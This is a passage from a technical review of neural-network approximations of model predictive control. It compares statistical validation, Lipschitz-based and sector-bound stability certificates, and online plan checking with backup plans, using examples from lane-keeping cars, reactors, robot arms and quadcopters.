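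They set η to 0.0051, which allows the network an error of about a quarter of one per cent of the coolant flow's range of 0 to 2. On the small lane-keeping car, whose wheels turn 28° to either side, the same relative accuracy would mean an error of 0.14°. The MathWorks network had a typical error of 1.5°, and the best imitator in the test by Vu and colleagues had an average error of 1.82°. A car may not need the same relative accuracy as a reactor, but the comparison suggests that the errors left by ordinary imitation training may be ten times too large.

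The network itself was small, with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons. Its training data came from a fine grid over the two state variables, which gave 1.6 million states with a valid plan. In the validation, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed. For a confidence of 99%, the Hoeffding margin is

√(ln 200 / 69,960) = 0.0087

so the probability of passing is at least about 0.9987 − 0.0087, or 99%. The network took 3 milliseconds per command where the MPC took 0.71 seconds on average. As the reactor needs a new command every 0.1 seconds, the MPC in this implementation would have been too slow to use.

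The whole procedure took roughly 500 hours on a four-core computer. Solving 1.6 million problems at 0.71 seconds each would account for about 315 of those hours. Hertneck and colleagues point out that parallel computing would cut the time considerably, but it would not make the grid practical for larger problems. The grid has 1,601 values for each variable, and one that fine for the six inputs of the MathWorks lane-keeping network would have more than 10¹⁹ points. Larger problems therefore need random samples or samples from simulated drives, which makes it harder to keep the error below η everywhere between the samples.

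### What the 99% refers to

The reactor result includes two 99% figures, a probability and a confidence. Hertneck and colleagues drew starting states uniformly from all those with a valid plan, and the 99% probability means that at least 99% of such draws should lead to a stable run within the limits. The 99% confidence means that if they repeated the whole validation many times, the stated bound would be wrong in at most 1% of the repetitions.

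Both figures are failure rates per starting state, not per hour of driving. Every gust and sudden bend in effect gives the car a new starting state. If one such event came every minute and 1% of them ended in failure, the car would fail about once every 100 minutes. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would fail about once every 167 hours.

The choice of distribution matters as much. The failing 1% of states may well form one cluster, such as states where the car is near the lane marking and pointing outwards. If real driving reaches that cluster ten times as often as uniform sampling does, the failure rate is 10%. Conversely, a uniform distribution may put much of its weight on states that a car never enters.

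All runs also take place in a simulator, which for the reactor uses the same equations as the MPC. If a vehicle simulator's equations overestimate tyre grip, they do so in every run, so more runs will not reveal the error.

Repeated testing creates a subtler problem, because each attempt is another chance for an inadequate network to pass by luck. The procedure adds runs until the test succeeds, and if it still fails with the maximum number, the engineer retrains the network and tries again. If ten inadequate networks each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be almost 10%. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a second test with fresh starting states after the first success.

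### Showing that failures are rare

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for very small failure rates. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 fails, the margin t must be no larger than 0.0001, which takes

ln 200 / (2 × 0.0001²) ≈ 265 million runs

even if not one of them fails. The rule for zero observed failures, by which 459 runs were enough for a failure rate of 1%, needs only about 46,000. (The same arithmetic governs how far cars must drive on public roads to show that crashes are rare.)

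The gap is so large because Hoeffding's margin is the same for every failure rate and has to be wide enough for the worst case, in which half of all runs fail. When almost none fail, the number of failures hardly varies from one test to the next, so a much narrower margin would do. The gap determines whether the test is practical, because comparing the network with the MPC means solving the MPC problem at each of the 3,000 steps of a one-minute drive. At the 6.75 milliseconds per command that Costa Vianna and colleagues measured, 46,000 drives would take one processor 11 days, and 265 million would take 170 years.

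The zero-failure rule has an obvious weakness, which is that a single failure ruins the test. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, give a formula that tolerates a fixed number s of failures. To show that the failure rate is at most f, it is enough to simulate

(s + L + √(2sL)) / f runs, with L = ln(M/δ)

M is the number of controllers the engineer tests on the same runs, so the formula also corrects for choosing the best of several. With one controller, three tolerated failures and the target of 1 in 10,000, the required number of runs rises from 46,000 to about 129,000.

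Another option is to run a fixed number of simulations and calculate an exact bound from the number of failures. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) does this with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly. About 45 of the reactor runs failed the error test. For those runs, the Clopper–Pearson method would give an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure probability, compared with 1% from Hoeffding's inequality.

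### Testing the error or testing the outcome

A run fails the error test if the error exceeds η at any point. The proof then does not cover that run, but the system may still have stayed well within its limits.

Yu and colleagues, for example, trained a network on 6 million samples to control a simulated benchmark system with two state variables. The network had to stay within 0.00026 of the MPC on a command range from −2 to 2, and did so in only 90.95% of 100,000 runs. From this result, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 99.999% confidence that the network meets this tolerance from at least 90.17% of starting states. A sharper inequality that uses the observed variance raises this only to 90.47%. In a separate test, all 500,000 runs reached the target without violating a limit. At the same confidence, the zero-failure rule bounds the failure rate at 0.0023%, about 4,000 times lower than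 the 9.5% that the error test could not rule out.

Counting violations directly also takes less computation, because it does not require the MPC's command at every step. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) does this, applying Hoeffding's inequality to observed stability and constraint satisfaction. In a simulator, there is little reason to prefer the error test as evidence of safety. The error test has an advantage when a method stronger than sampling can establish the error bound, as *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) attempts.

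Tightening the constraints remains useful even if the test does not account for the approximation error, because it gives the network a more cautious expert to copy. Karg and colleagues showed this with a simulated kite that tows a boat. The kite must stay at least 100 metres high but pulls hardest near that limit. The simulation included random wind, an uncertain glide ratio and noisy measurements, and they could not derive bounds for the separate errors. So they trained four networks on experts with different height margins and tested them all on the same 1,388 one-minute runs, with three failures allowed.

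| Extra height in the expert's plan (m) | Runs without a violation | Average pull (kN) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 660 | 227.5 |
| 2 | 1,380 | 226.0 |
| 4 | 1,385 | 224.2 |
| 6 | 1,387 | 222.2 |

The networks with margins of 4 and 6 metres passed. For each, the probability of a violation within a minute is at most 2%, with a confidence of 99.9999%. The 4-metre margin reduced the pull by only 1.5%.

Karg and colleagues stress that such a statement holds only if the assumed distributions are right. They therefore tested the 4-metre network again with starting states, average wind and glide ratio drawn from three other distributions. It would have passed each time, with 1,385 to 1,387 successful runs. This is reassuring about moderate mistakes in the assumed distributions, but under a distribution with a long tail of extreme values, the height to spare in the fourth-worst run fell from 32 centimetres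 to 4.

### Sharing the margin between network and model

On real hardware, the network's error is not the only disturbance. Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, extended the method to a robot arm by dividing the tolerated disturbance into two parts. Let w be the largest displacement of the next state that the robust MPC can tolerate, and let w₁ be the largest displacement that the mismatch between model and arm can cause. The network may then use whatever is left:

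displacement due to the network's error ≤ w − w₁

The two displacements together cannot exceed w, so the MPC's guarantees also hold for the network. Measuring the network's error by its effect on the next state also makes the test less strict, since a command error that barely changes the arm's next state uses little of the margin.

The part of the disturbance bound that covers model error has to come from measurements. For a slower version of the MPC, Nubert and colleagues compared predicted with observed movements, found a largest mismatch of 0.06, and designed for 0.1 as a precaution. This is sensible, but the guarantee then depends on the measured movements including something close to the worst case. They also found that the mismatch grew with acceleration, so a bound based on gentle movements would have been too low for fast ones.

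The network had 11 inputs (eight for the state of the arm and three for the target position), 20 hidden layers and about 5 million parameters. Nubert and colleagues trained it on about 50 million samples. It computed a command in 1 millisecond, 200 times faster than the MPC, but met the error criterion at only about 90% of the sampled points. If the errors were independent, the network would meet the criterion at every step of a 50-step run with a probability of about 0.5%. The real figure is probably higher, because errors at neighbouring states are not independent. Still, they acknowledge that 90% of points is not enough for a guarantee on full trajectories. They saw no failures in the experiments, although the arm sometimes exceeded its acceleration limits. They attribute this mainly to an aggressive inner feedback loop and measurement noise.

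Simulation also only partly checks the theory's requirement that the network's error stay within its share of the disturbance bound in every state with a valid plan. It covers only the states on simulated trajectories, and model mismatch will take the real arm through others.

### Copying the test without the margin

Researchers have also applied the validation test to controllers that lack the robust design behind it. Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, trained a network to control the motor of a power tool that tightens bolts with rapid hammer blows. The tool needs a command every millisecond, but on a desktop processor the MPC took 116 milliseconds on average and the network took 0.24. In 97.99% of 35,000 simulated runs, the network's error stayed below 2% of the output range throughout. From this result,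 Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the error would stay below that limit in at least 97.1% of all such runs.

This shows that the network closely copies the MPC in simulation, but it does not establish safety in the sense of Hertneck and colleagues, because the MPC has soft limits and no tightening to absorb a 2% error. Nothing in the design connects that 2% to a limit the hammer must not cross. However, both the MPC and the network kept the hammer within its range over 40 simulated blows, while the tool's ordinary speed controller repeatedly did not.

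In the test on a real wrench, the network was in control for about a second. It should have held the angle at each blow at 0.2 radians, but the angle settled at about 0.16. Benazet and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the model and the tool. The hammer stayed within its range, but it also did so under the speed controller, because the load was moderate. The run therefore showed that the network can control a real wrench from an embedded microcontroller, but it did not test whether the network can keep the hammer within that range when the speed controller would not.

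### Road vehicles

No published study appears to have applied the whole argument to a road vehicle, from a tightened MPC to validated closed-loop runs. Rose and colleagues observe that real-world implementations of approximate MPC are rare, and mention a small hydraulic plant and the robot arm of Nubert and colleagues. Their own work with a small car set no limits on its position and included no statistical validation. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020) covers a similar subject, using a network to imitate an MPC on the four-state lane-keeping model. It relies on regions of attraction, which are sets of starting states from which the car provably settles, rather than on sampled runs.

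To apply the method to the lane-keeping car, engineers would first have to change the expert, because the MPC of Vu and colleagues has soft lane limits without tightening. A network could match it to within η and still leave the lane. The engineers would also have to draw both random roads and random starting states, because the curvature ahead is one of the network's inputs, and no single distribution of bends suits both a motorway and a mountain pass. Finally, they would have to measure how far the tyres, the wind and the camera can make the car's state deviate from the prediction. If that deviation alone reached the tolerated total, no network would be accurate enough.

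## Proofs that cover every state in a set

Validating a network in simulation always leaves some states untested. Two kinds of proof cover every state in a set. The first bounds the difference between the network's output and the MPC's in each of those states, so that a robust MPC's guarantee also holds for the network, without allowing for a failure rate. The second shows, without using the MPC, that the network stabilises a model of the car.

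### The error between two training samples

Suppose the network steers within 0.1° of the MPC when the car is 20 centimetres left of the line. A limit on how fast both commands change with position would also bound the error at nearby positions. Without one, either command could change abruptly between 20 and 20.5 centimetres. If the MPC's command changes by at most 40° per metre and the network's by at most 50° per metre, their difference can grow by at most 90 × 0.005 = 0.45° over that half centimetre. The error at 20.5 centimetres is then at most 0.55°.

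Such a limit is a Lipschitz constant. A function f has the Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for any two states x and y. Let L₁ be the constant of the network and L₂ that of the MPC, let η₀ be the largest error on the training samples, and let s be the sample nearest to a state x. Then

|π(x) − u\*(x)| ≤ |π(x) − π(s)| + |π(s) − u\*(s)| + |u\*(s) − u\*(x)|

≤ L₁|x − s| + η₀ + L₂|x − s|

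The error therefore never exceeds the tolerated η if every state has a sample within the distance

r = (η − η₀) / (L₁ + L₂)

*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) derived this condition and combined it with a robust MPC. The engineer calculates r first and then generates data to match, whereas Hertneck and colleagues trained a network first and then tested whether its error was small enough.

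An upper bound on the network's constant is easy to prove. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a known factor, and the product of these factors bounds L₁. The MPC's constant is harder to find because no simple formula describes its command. Engineers can still calculate it for a linear MPC, but they usually have to estimate it for a nonlinear one.

### Six million samples for four states

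*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, October 2026) extended the method. Its main example is a simulated chemical reactor whose four states are the concentrations of four substances, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed, between 1 and 1.5.

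They designed a robust MPC that tolerates a command error of 0.05, a tenth of the command's range, and required the network to match its training samples to within 0.01. For the MPC they estimated a Lipschitz constant of 3.15. For the network they fixed a limit of 3.5 and scaled the weights down whenever a training step exceeded it. The required distance is then

r = (0.05 − 0.01) / (3.5 + 3.15) = 0.0060

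Covering the set of permitted starting states this densely took 6,417,883 samples. The MPC needed 20.7 milliseconds per command on a laptop, so running it on every sample, one after another, would take about 37 hours.

The trained network computed a command in 0.59 milliseconds. It violated no limits in 100 simulated runs of 160 steps, some starting close to the edge of the permitted set. Its largest error was 0.00086, 58 times smaller than the guaranteed bound of 0.05. The proof has to allow for the network and the MPC changing at their fastest in opposite directions between every pair of samples. This rarely happens, so most of the data was probably needed to complete the proof rather than to make the network accurate.

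The proof's reasoning is deterministic, but it also depends on two estimates that come from sampling. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen took the MPC's constant from the steepest slope measured at 10,000 states, so the true constant could be higher but not lower. The network matched its samples to within 0.0014 instead of the required 0.01, so the error bound would still hold if the true constant were as high as 4.6, or 45% above the estimate. They also estimated the set of permitted starting states, using a grid with 21 values per concentration.

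### How data needs grow with dimension

Even with only four states, covering the set takes millions of samples, as a simple grid estimate shows. If an n-dimensional state space is divided into cubes of side a, with a sample at the centre of each, the corners of a cube are a√n/2 from its sample. To keep them within r, a can be at most 2r/√n. For the reactor this limit is 0.0060, so the range of 0.4 needs 67 cubes in each direction, or 67⁴ ≈ 20 million. About 31% of the states on the coarser 21-value grid were permitted starting states. Applying that share to the cubes leaves 6.3 million, close to the number of samples actually used.

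The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of inputs, keeping r, the range and the solving time the same and discarding no states.

| Inputs | Samples | Time to solve them one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,304 | 48 seconds |
| 4 | 20 million | 5 days |
| 6 | 300 billion | 200 years |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 4 million years |

Parallel computing helps with the third row but not the fourth, and the lane-keeping network of Vu and colleagues has eight inputs. Halving r for a stricter tolerance multiplies the number of samples by 2ⁿ, which is 256 for eight inputs.

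A proof can need many samples even when there are few inputs. The second example in the October 2026 work is a drone that moves only up and down, with two states, height and vertical speed. It still needed 1.2 million samples, because r was 0.022 while height ranged over 60 metres and speed over 50 metres per second.

Better training can increase r. Alsmeier and colleagues trained a network to match both the value and the slope of the MPC's command at each sample, and penalized large weights. On a simulated pendulum, this lowered both the error on the samples and the network's Lipschitz constant. Samples can also be spread unevenly. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) describes a controller that uses stored MPC solutions directly instead of a network. Its guarantee limits the extra cost relative to the MPC's own cost, so the permitted distance to the nearest sample grows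 with the cost at that sample, and the data can be sparse where the cost is high. Both methods reduce the number of samples needed, but neither removes the exponential growth.

Even unlimited data would not give a useful bound for Vu and colleagues' network, because the network receives less information than the MPC. When two situations give the network identical inputs but the MPC's commands differ, the network's error must be at least half that difference in at least one of them.

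### Where the MPC's command jumps

The bound fails if the MPC's command jumps, because a function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant. With a linear model and a quadratic cost, the command has kinks but no jumps. In nonlinear problems it can jump. For example, if there is a bollard in the middle of the lane, the best plan passes it on the left when the car is slightly left of centre and on the right when the car is slightly right of centre. At the centre, the best command jumps from a left turn to a right turn.

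A network whose output varies continuously cannot copy this jump. It must produce every command between the left turn and the right turn, including straight ahead into the bollard. More data narrows the range of positions where this happens but never removes it, and somewhere near the centre the error is always at least half the jump.

Alsmeier and colleagues assumed that the MPC's command has a single Lipschitz constant everywhere, and acknowledged that this can't be guaranteed for nonlinear MPC in general. The October 2026 version needs only a local constant around each state. It uses an optimisation theorem under which the best plan varies smoothly as long as the same limits stay active and some regularity conditions hold. The nearby training sample must then lie in the same smooth region as the state. Dense sampling alone does not ensure this, because a region thinner than r may contain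 no sample. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen leave this as a condition of their theorem and suggest sampling more densely than r requires.

States exactly on the border between two regions are still a problem, so the theorem assumes that small random disturbances constantly act on the system. The chance of landing exactly on a border is then zero, and the guarantees hold with probability one.

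This relaxation allows the MPC's commands to jump by at most about 2η. If the theorem's conditions hold for two states just on either side of a jump, the network is within η of the MPC at each, and the network's own command barely changes between them. The reactor's proof therefore allows jumps of up to 0.1, a fifth of the command's range. The bollard example would be ruled out unless the MPC were robust to very large steering errors. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen also assume that the solver stays with one family of solutions as the state changes. If its solutions always passed the bollard on the left, the jump would disappear, provided there was room on the left from every state in the set. Such a rule is harder to find for a car in traffic, which has to choose between braking behind a cyclist and overtaking.

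### Proving stability without the expert

The alternative is to analyse the network and the car together, without comparing the network's steering with the MPC's. This method needs a Lyapunov function for the closed loop, and the network's nonlinear activation functions make one hard to find.

An example with one state and one neuron shows how to get round them. Let x⁺ = x + u, so that an offset remains until the controller acts, as a car's lateral offset does. The network is u = −0.5y with y = tanh(x), a smooth S-shaped function, and the candidate Lyapunov function is V(x) = x². Over one step it changes by

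V(x⁺) − V(x) = (x − 0.5y)² − x² = −xy + 0.25y²

For x between −1.9 and 1.9, the graph of tanh lies between the lines through zero with slopes 0.5 and 1. Hence

(y − 0.5x)(x − y) ≥ 0

This is called a sector bound. Since the product is never negative, adding two-thirds of it to the change in V can only make the result larger. But the result is

−x²/3 − 5y²/12

which is negative whenever x is not zero. So V falls at every step, and because it falls, the state also stays between −1.9 and 1.9, where the sector bound holds. The proof never uses the formula for tanh. It would work for any neuron whose graph lies between the same two lines.

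A full network has many neurons, and the same calculation becomes a condition on a matrix. Collect the inputs of all the neurons in a list z and their outputs in a list y. Apart from the activation functions everything is linear, so without constant offsets the network and car obey

z = Gx + Hy, u = Cy, x⁺ = Ax + BCy

where G, H and C contain the network's weights. The Lyapunov function is V(x) = xᵀPx, with a matrix P that makes V positive for every x other than zero. Neuron i has a sector bound with slopes αᵢ and 1, and its product enters the sum with a weight 2λᵢ, where λᵢ ≥ 0. The closed loop is stable if

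V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2Σλᵢ(yᵢ − αᵢzᵢ)(zᵢ − yᵢ) < 0

for all x and y that are not both zero. Every term on the left is a square or a product of two entries of x and y. The left-hand side can therefore be written as a quadratic form with a symmetric matrix M, made up of the blocks

M₁₁ = AᵀPA − P − 2GᵀDΛG

M₁₂ = AᵀPBC + Gᵀ(I + D)Λ − 2GᵀDΛH

M₂₂ = (BC)ᵀP(BC) − 2Λ + Λ(I + D)H + Hᵀ(I + D)Λ − 2HᵀDΛH

Here I is the identity matrix, and D and Λ are diagonal matrices with entries αᵢ and λᵢ. The condition is that M is negative definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are below zero. For a given network, M depends linearly on P and Λ, so a standard convex solver can search for values that meet the condition. If it finds them, they prove that the network is stable. If it doesn't, the network may still be stable, because the sector bounds also allow for many other networks.

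*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) gives the full proof, including the set of states in which it holds. A slope αᵢ above zero is valid only while the neuron's input stays within some interval, so the ellipsoid of states with V(x) ≤ 1 must lie where the first layer's inputs stay within chosen limits. The limits for later layers are derived from those. A car that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it, because V only falls.

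If the same ellipsoid fits inside the lane limits, it also guarantees that the car stays in its lane. For a limit of h on the lateral error, this requires the first diagonal entry of P⁻¹ to be at most h². The guarantee then holds for all later time, whereas a reachable-set calculation usually covers only a limited period.

### A certified car at motorway speed

Yin and colleagues applied the method to a model of a 1.67-tonne car travelling at 28 metres per second (about 100 kilometres per hour). The network had two layers of 32 neurons and was trained by reinforcement learning, not from an MPC. The analysis included a 30° steering limit, which has a sector bound just as a neuron does. It also allowed for unknown actuator behaviour with a gain of up to 10% of the command.

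A wider interval for the neurons' inputs leaves room for a larger ellipsoid, but it lowers the slopes αᵢ and weakens the sector bounds. With sector bounds alone, the solver found a certificate for first-layer inputs up to ±0.67. Adding constraints that link each neuron's behaviour at successive steps raised this limit to ±1.4. With the interval fixed at ±0.6, these constraints increased the volume of the certified ellipsoid by about 85%.

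This speed is much more relevant than 0.15 metres per second, and the analysis includes a steering limit and some model error. But it uses the linear tyre model and covers only a straight road, although training included bends with radii down to 200 metres. The network was never tested on a real car.

### Paying for a larger region with accuracy

Checking a finished network is a convex problem, but training a network to pass is not, because M contains products of the weights with P and Λ. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, a companion work from 2020 by Yin, Seiler, Jin and Arcak, handles this with a change of variables. The stability condition is convex in the new variables, and a separate equation ties them to the network's actual weights. Training alternates between fitting the expert's data and satisfying the stability condition, and gradually pulls the two sets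 of variables together. It minimises

c₁ × imitation loss − c₂ × log det(P⁻¹)

where a larger determinant means a larger certified ellipsoid.

For the lane-keeping model, the expert was an explicit MPC with a five-step horizon, and the network had two layers of ten neurons. Raising c₂ from 100 to 500 increased the determinant from 543 to 663. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so the certified region grew by about 10%, but the simulated steering and motion followed the MPC's less closely.

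A less accurate imitation is not necessarily less safe. In another example, which used an aircraft model, both networks had larger certified regions than the simple linear controller they imitated. An engineer who wants a stable controller may prefer such a network to a more faithful copy. But relying on the robust MPC's guarantee requires a small imitation error, and the two kinds of proof then place conflicting demands on training.

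In the car example, training stopped after 20 rounds with a remaining mismatch of 0.14 in one case and 0.08 in the other between the network's weights and the weights that satisfied the stability condition. Strictly, the certificate applies only to the latter weights. Running the convex test again on the finished network would show whether it also passes. The permitted region is also large, allowing up to 2 metres of lateral error and 1 radian (57°) of heading error. A 2-metre error would put most cars in the next lane, and a 1-radian error is far outside the range in which the linear model is accurate. Tighter limits would make the certificate more meaningful but the certified region smaller.

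The method is also better suited to small networks, because the solver's computing time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, which grows quickly with the number of neurons.

### The certificate for the small car

Vu and colleagues use a certificate of this kind when training the controller for their lane-keeping car. They define the certificate margin μ as how far M's largest eigenvalue lies below zero, so the network is certified when μ is positive. The training loss of their hybrid method includes the term −log μ, which grows without limit as μ approaches zero and so pushes the network away from the edge of the certified set.

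A new network that fails the test is either trained further or corrected by a method called safe projection, which searches for the smallest change in the weights, measured by the sum of squares, that makes the network pass. If the search succeeds, the resulting network is certified by construction, but the search is not convex and may fail.

Certified DAgger adds this test to the DAgger loop, with the aim that no unstable network ever steers the car. It starts from a certified network, and each new network must pass the test before it drives and collects data.

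All six networks passed, with margins from 0.0214 for plain behaviour cloning to 0.0362 for the hybrid with DAgger. Vu and colleagues point out that the margin rises from behaviour cloning to the hybrid and again with DAgger. This ranking means little by itself, because margins are comparable only if all the matrices have the same scale, and the published method does not fix one. Doubling both P and Λ doubles every entry of M, and therefore the margin, without changing the network. The plain behaviour-cloning network also passed although its loss has no stability term, so the experiment doesn't show that the certificate affected which networks were allowed to drive.

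A more serious problem is that no network can pass the test as published. Vu and colleagues use sector bounds with a lower slope of zero for every neuron, so D is zero and the first block of M reduces to AᵀPA − P. This block describes the car when every neuron outputs zero, which a lower slope of zero permits, so the car receives no steering correction. If M is negative definite, this block must be too, so V must fall even without steering. But a car that is half a metre left of the line and parallel to it stays half a metre left, so its state does not change and V does not fall. In the matrices, the first column of the car's continuous-time matrix is zero, so the first block of M has a zero in its top left corner and the largest eigenvalue of M cannot be negative. Allowing an eigenvalue of exactly zero would not fix the test, because a car with a small heading error and no steering keeps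 drifting away from the line.

The one-neuron example fails in the same way if its lower slope is zero instead of 0.5, because the x² term disappears. A positive lower slope fixes this because it guarantees that the neuron responds to an offset. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* had already described a lower slope of zero as too coarse for stability analysis.

The reported margins must therefore come from a different calculation than the published one. Vu and colleagues may have used tighter sector bounds or a model that already included some stabilising feedback, or the calculation may contain an error. The published proof does not establish that the networks are stable, though they may well be, and the track test suggests that they are under its conditions.

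### What a valid certificate would cover

Tighter sector bounds could fix the test, but a pass would still apply to a simpler loop than the one on the track. The network in the analysis receives the four error states. The deployed network receives only two of these, the lateral and heading errors, along with four curvature values, the speed and the previous steering angle.

Some of these differences are easy to handle. Yin and colleagues show how to adapt the matrix condition to a network that sees only part of the state, so the condition can be used even though the network doesn't receive the error rates. The previous steering angle must be added as a fifth state because it gives the controller a memory, and feedback through that memory can cause oscillations that a four-state analysis would miss. Speed is harder to handle because it changes A and B as well as the network's input. A certificate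 for 0.15 metres per second would be valid only at that speed, unless the analysis covered a range of speeds.

Curvature is the hardest factor to handle. The analysis assumes either that a separate correction cancels the effect of curvature or that curvature is a known input around which the car is regulated. If the network has to supply that correction from its four curvature values, the analysis does not cover the network's errors in doing so. On a track where the curvature keeps changing, the car never settles at zero error, so it would be more useful to prove that limited curvature causes only a limited deviation.

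Vu and colleagues subtract the network's output at zero error before the analysis. If a real network steers half a degree left when the car is centred on a straight road, the car will not settle on the line. The 2020 imitation method avoids this by removing all constant offsets from the network, which somewhat limits what the network can represent.

Finally, the certificate establishes stability but not constraint satisfaction, because the ellipsoids on which V is constant need not fit inside the lane. Certified DAgger therefore can't guarantee that the vehicle stays in the lane during data collection, so it was sensible to keep the MPC ready to take over, even assuming every certificate was valid.

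### Certifying the cost of a plan

Both approaches are difficult to use with nonlinear models. Lipschitz bounds need a great deal of data, and the matrix condition starts from a linear model, although it can treat some nonlinearities as disturbances. In November 2026, Wang, Margellos and Cannon proposed a third approach in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. They measure how far the objective value of the network's plan exceeds that of the best plan, and reuse the shifted-plan argument for ordinary MPC.

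Their network outputs a whole plan instead of one command, and a correction step adjusts the plan to meet the constraints. Let c(x) be the cost of the corrected plan and J(x) the cost of the best one. With ℓ for the stage cost of the step just taken, shifting the corrected plan gives a valid plan for the next state x⁺ that costs at most c(x) − ℓ, so

J(x⁺) ≤ c(x) − ℓ

Measure x from the target, and suppose that ℓ is at least q|x|² and that the corrected plan costs at most p|x|² + β more than the best one, with p smaller than q. Then

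J(x⁺) − J(x) ≤ −(q − p)|x|² + β

Far from the target, the first term dominates and J falls. Close to it, β can outweigh that term, so the system may settle in a small region around the target instead of reaching it, which is called practical stability. If β is zero, the system converges to the target. The network's individual commands don't have to be close to the MPC's, as long as its plans are valid and their objective values are nearly as low.

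This theorem is deterministic, but it requires a valid corrected plan and the same limit on the extra cost in every state of the set. Checking the second requirement involves finding a lower bound on J(x) and an upper bound on c(x). The lower bound is also deterministic and comes from a convex problem that allows every trajectory the real system could follow and some it could not, so its lowest cost can't exceed the real system's. An algorithm then splits the set of trajectories into smaller pieces to tighten the bound.

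The upper bound on c(x) is probabilistic. The method divides the starting states into subregions and in each one fits a linear function that lies above the cost at 165 random states. With 99% confidence, the function then lies above the true cost for at least 95% of the states in that subregion. Because this confidence applies to each subregion separately, the guaranteed confidence that every bound reaches 95% coverage would be only about 37% for a hundred subregions. More samples could raise it, but the guarantee would still leave out some states. Wang, Margellos and Cannon acknowledge that the probabilistic bound does not by itself establish closed-loop stability, because the theorem requires the bound to hold at every state.

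The method was tested on a simulated pair of connected water tanks, with two states and a ten-step plan. After 200 rounds of subdivision, the computed β was zero over much of the region and positive mainly near the target. Allowing a larger p made β smaller but weakened the guaranteed convergence speed.

The requirement that every corrected plan be valid was almost met. Across 6,372 starting states from the network's own training data, correction raised the share with a valid plan from 38.56% to 99.92%, leaving about five without one. To make the whole argument deterministic, the method would need a proven upper bound on the cost of the corrected plan and a correction step that never fails.

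## Checking and correcting each command before it is applied

A proof that covers a whole set of states requires the network to perform well in every one of them. The requirement is much weaker if the controller checks the network's plan only for the car's current state and keeps an older plan for when the check fails. A bad plan then reduces performance somewhat, but safety no longer depends on how accurate the network is.

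### A plan, a check and a backup

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Their network outputs a whole plan u(0), …, u(N−1), because a single command does not show whether the system can stay safe afterwards. The controller also stores a backup plan that it knows to be valid. At every step it does the following:

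1. Measure the state and compute the network's plan.
2. Simulate the plan with the model. Check that all commands and predicted states stay within their limits and that the last state lies in the terminal set S.
3. If the plan passes and costs no more than the backup, adopt it. Otherwise, adopt the backup.
4. Apply the first command of the adopted plan.
5. Form the next backup from the remaining commands, followed by the simple controller's command Kx(N).

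The check takes one simulation of N steps. An MPC solver needs at least one such simulation in each of its many iterations.

### Why there is always a valid backup

The proof is by induction. Suppose the stored backup is valid at the present step. The controller adopts either this backup or a plan that has just passed the check, so the adopted plan is valid. The controller then shifts the adopted plan, as in ordinary MPC, to form the new backup, which is also valid if the model is correct. Therefore, if the model is correct and the controller starts with a valid backup, it has one at every later step, and the system never leaves its limits.

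The cost comparison in step 3 makes the system approach its target. Let c(k) be the cost of the plan adopted at step k, and ℓ(k) the stage cost of that step. The new backup costs at most c(k) − ℓ(k), and the controller adopts a different plan only if that plan is at least as cheap. Hence

c(k+1) ≤ c(k) − ℓ(k)

Adding this up over all steps shows that the stage costs sum to at most c(0). Because they are non-negative and their sum is finite, they must shrink to zero, so the system converges to the target.

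This argument does not depend on the approximation error, so a network with random weights would be just as safe, but the controller would hardly ever use its plans. After N rejections in a row, the controller would have used up the last plan it adopted, and every further command would come from the simple controller.

The network's accuracy still affects performance, so Hose and colleagues train it on an MPC with tightened constraints, as Hertneck and colleagues did. But if an error exceeds the margin, the online check simply rejects the plan.

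### Results for a simulated quadcopter

Hose and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated quadcopter with ten states and three commands, flying next to a wall. Each plan covers ten steps of 0.1 seconds. They trained a network with about a million parameters on 9.6 million MPC solutions, which took about 4,100 core-hours to compute. Only 72% of the network's plans for 100,000 new states were valid.

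The network alone kept 84.8% of runs within the limits. Adding the check raised this to 100%, and the controller used the backup in only 8.16% of steps. In one run, the network alone flew the quadcopter into the wall, but using the backup for three steps prevented the crash. So a network that fails in about one run in seven may need correcting in only a small share of steps.

Each decision took 0.21 milliseconds, with 0.065 for the network and 0.146 for checking its plan in simulation. This was less than a tenth of the time needed for a single solver iteration. Solving the whole problem took about 10,000 times as long as a decision, partly because the solver did not start from the previous solution.

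The second test system, a chemical reactor, was easier. The network's plans were valid in over 99% of test states, and 99.9% of runs were safe even without the check. Yet the controller used the backup in 48.8% of steps, almost always because the backup plan had a lower cost. Close to the target, both plans have a cost near zero, so the strict comparison can reject a good proposal over a negligible difference.

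### Training a network to pass the check

Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, relax this comparison. Their method, Seq-AMPC, accepts a valid proposal if

cost of proposal ≤ cost of backup + e(k)

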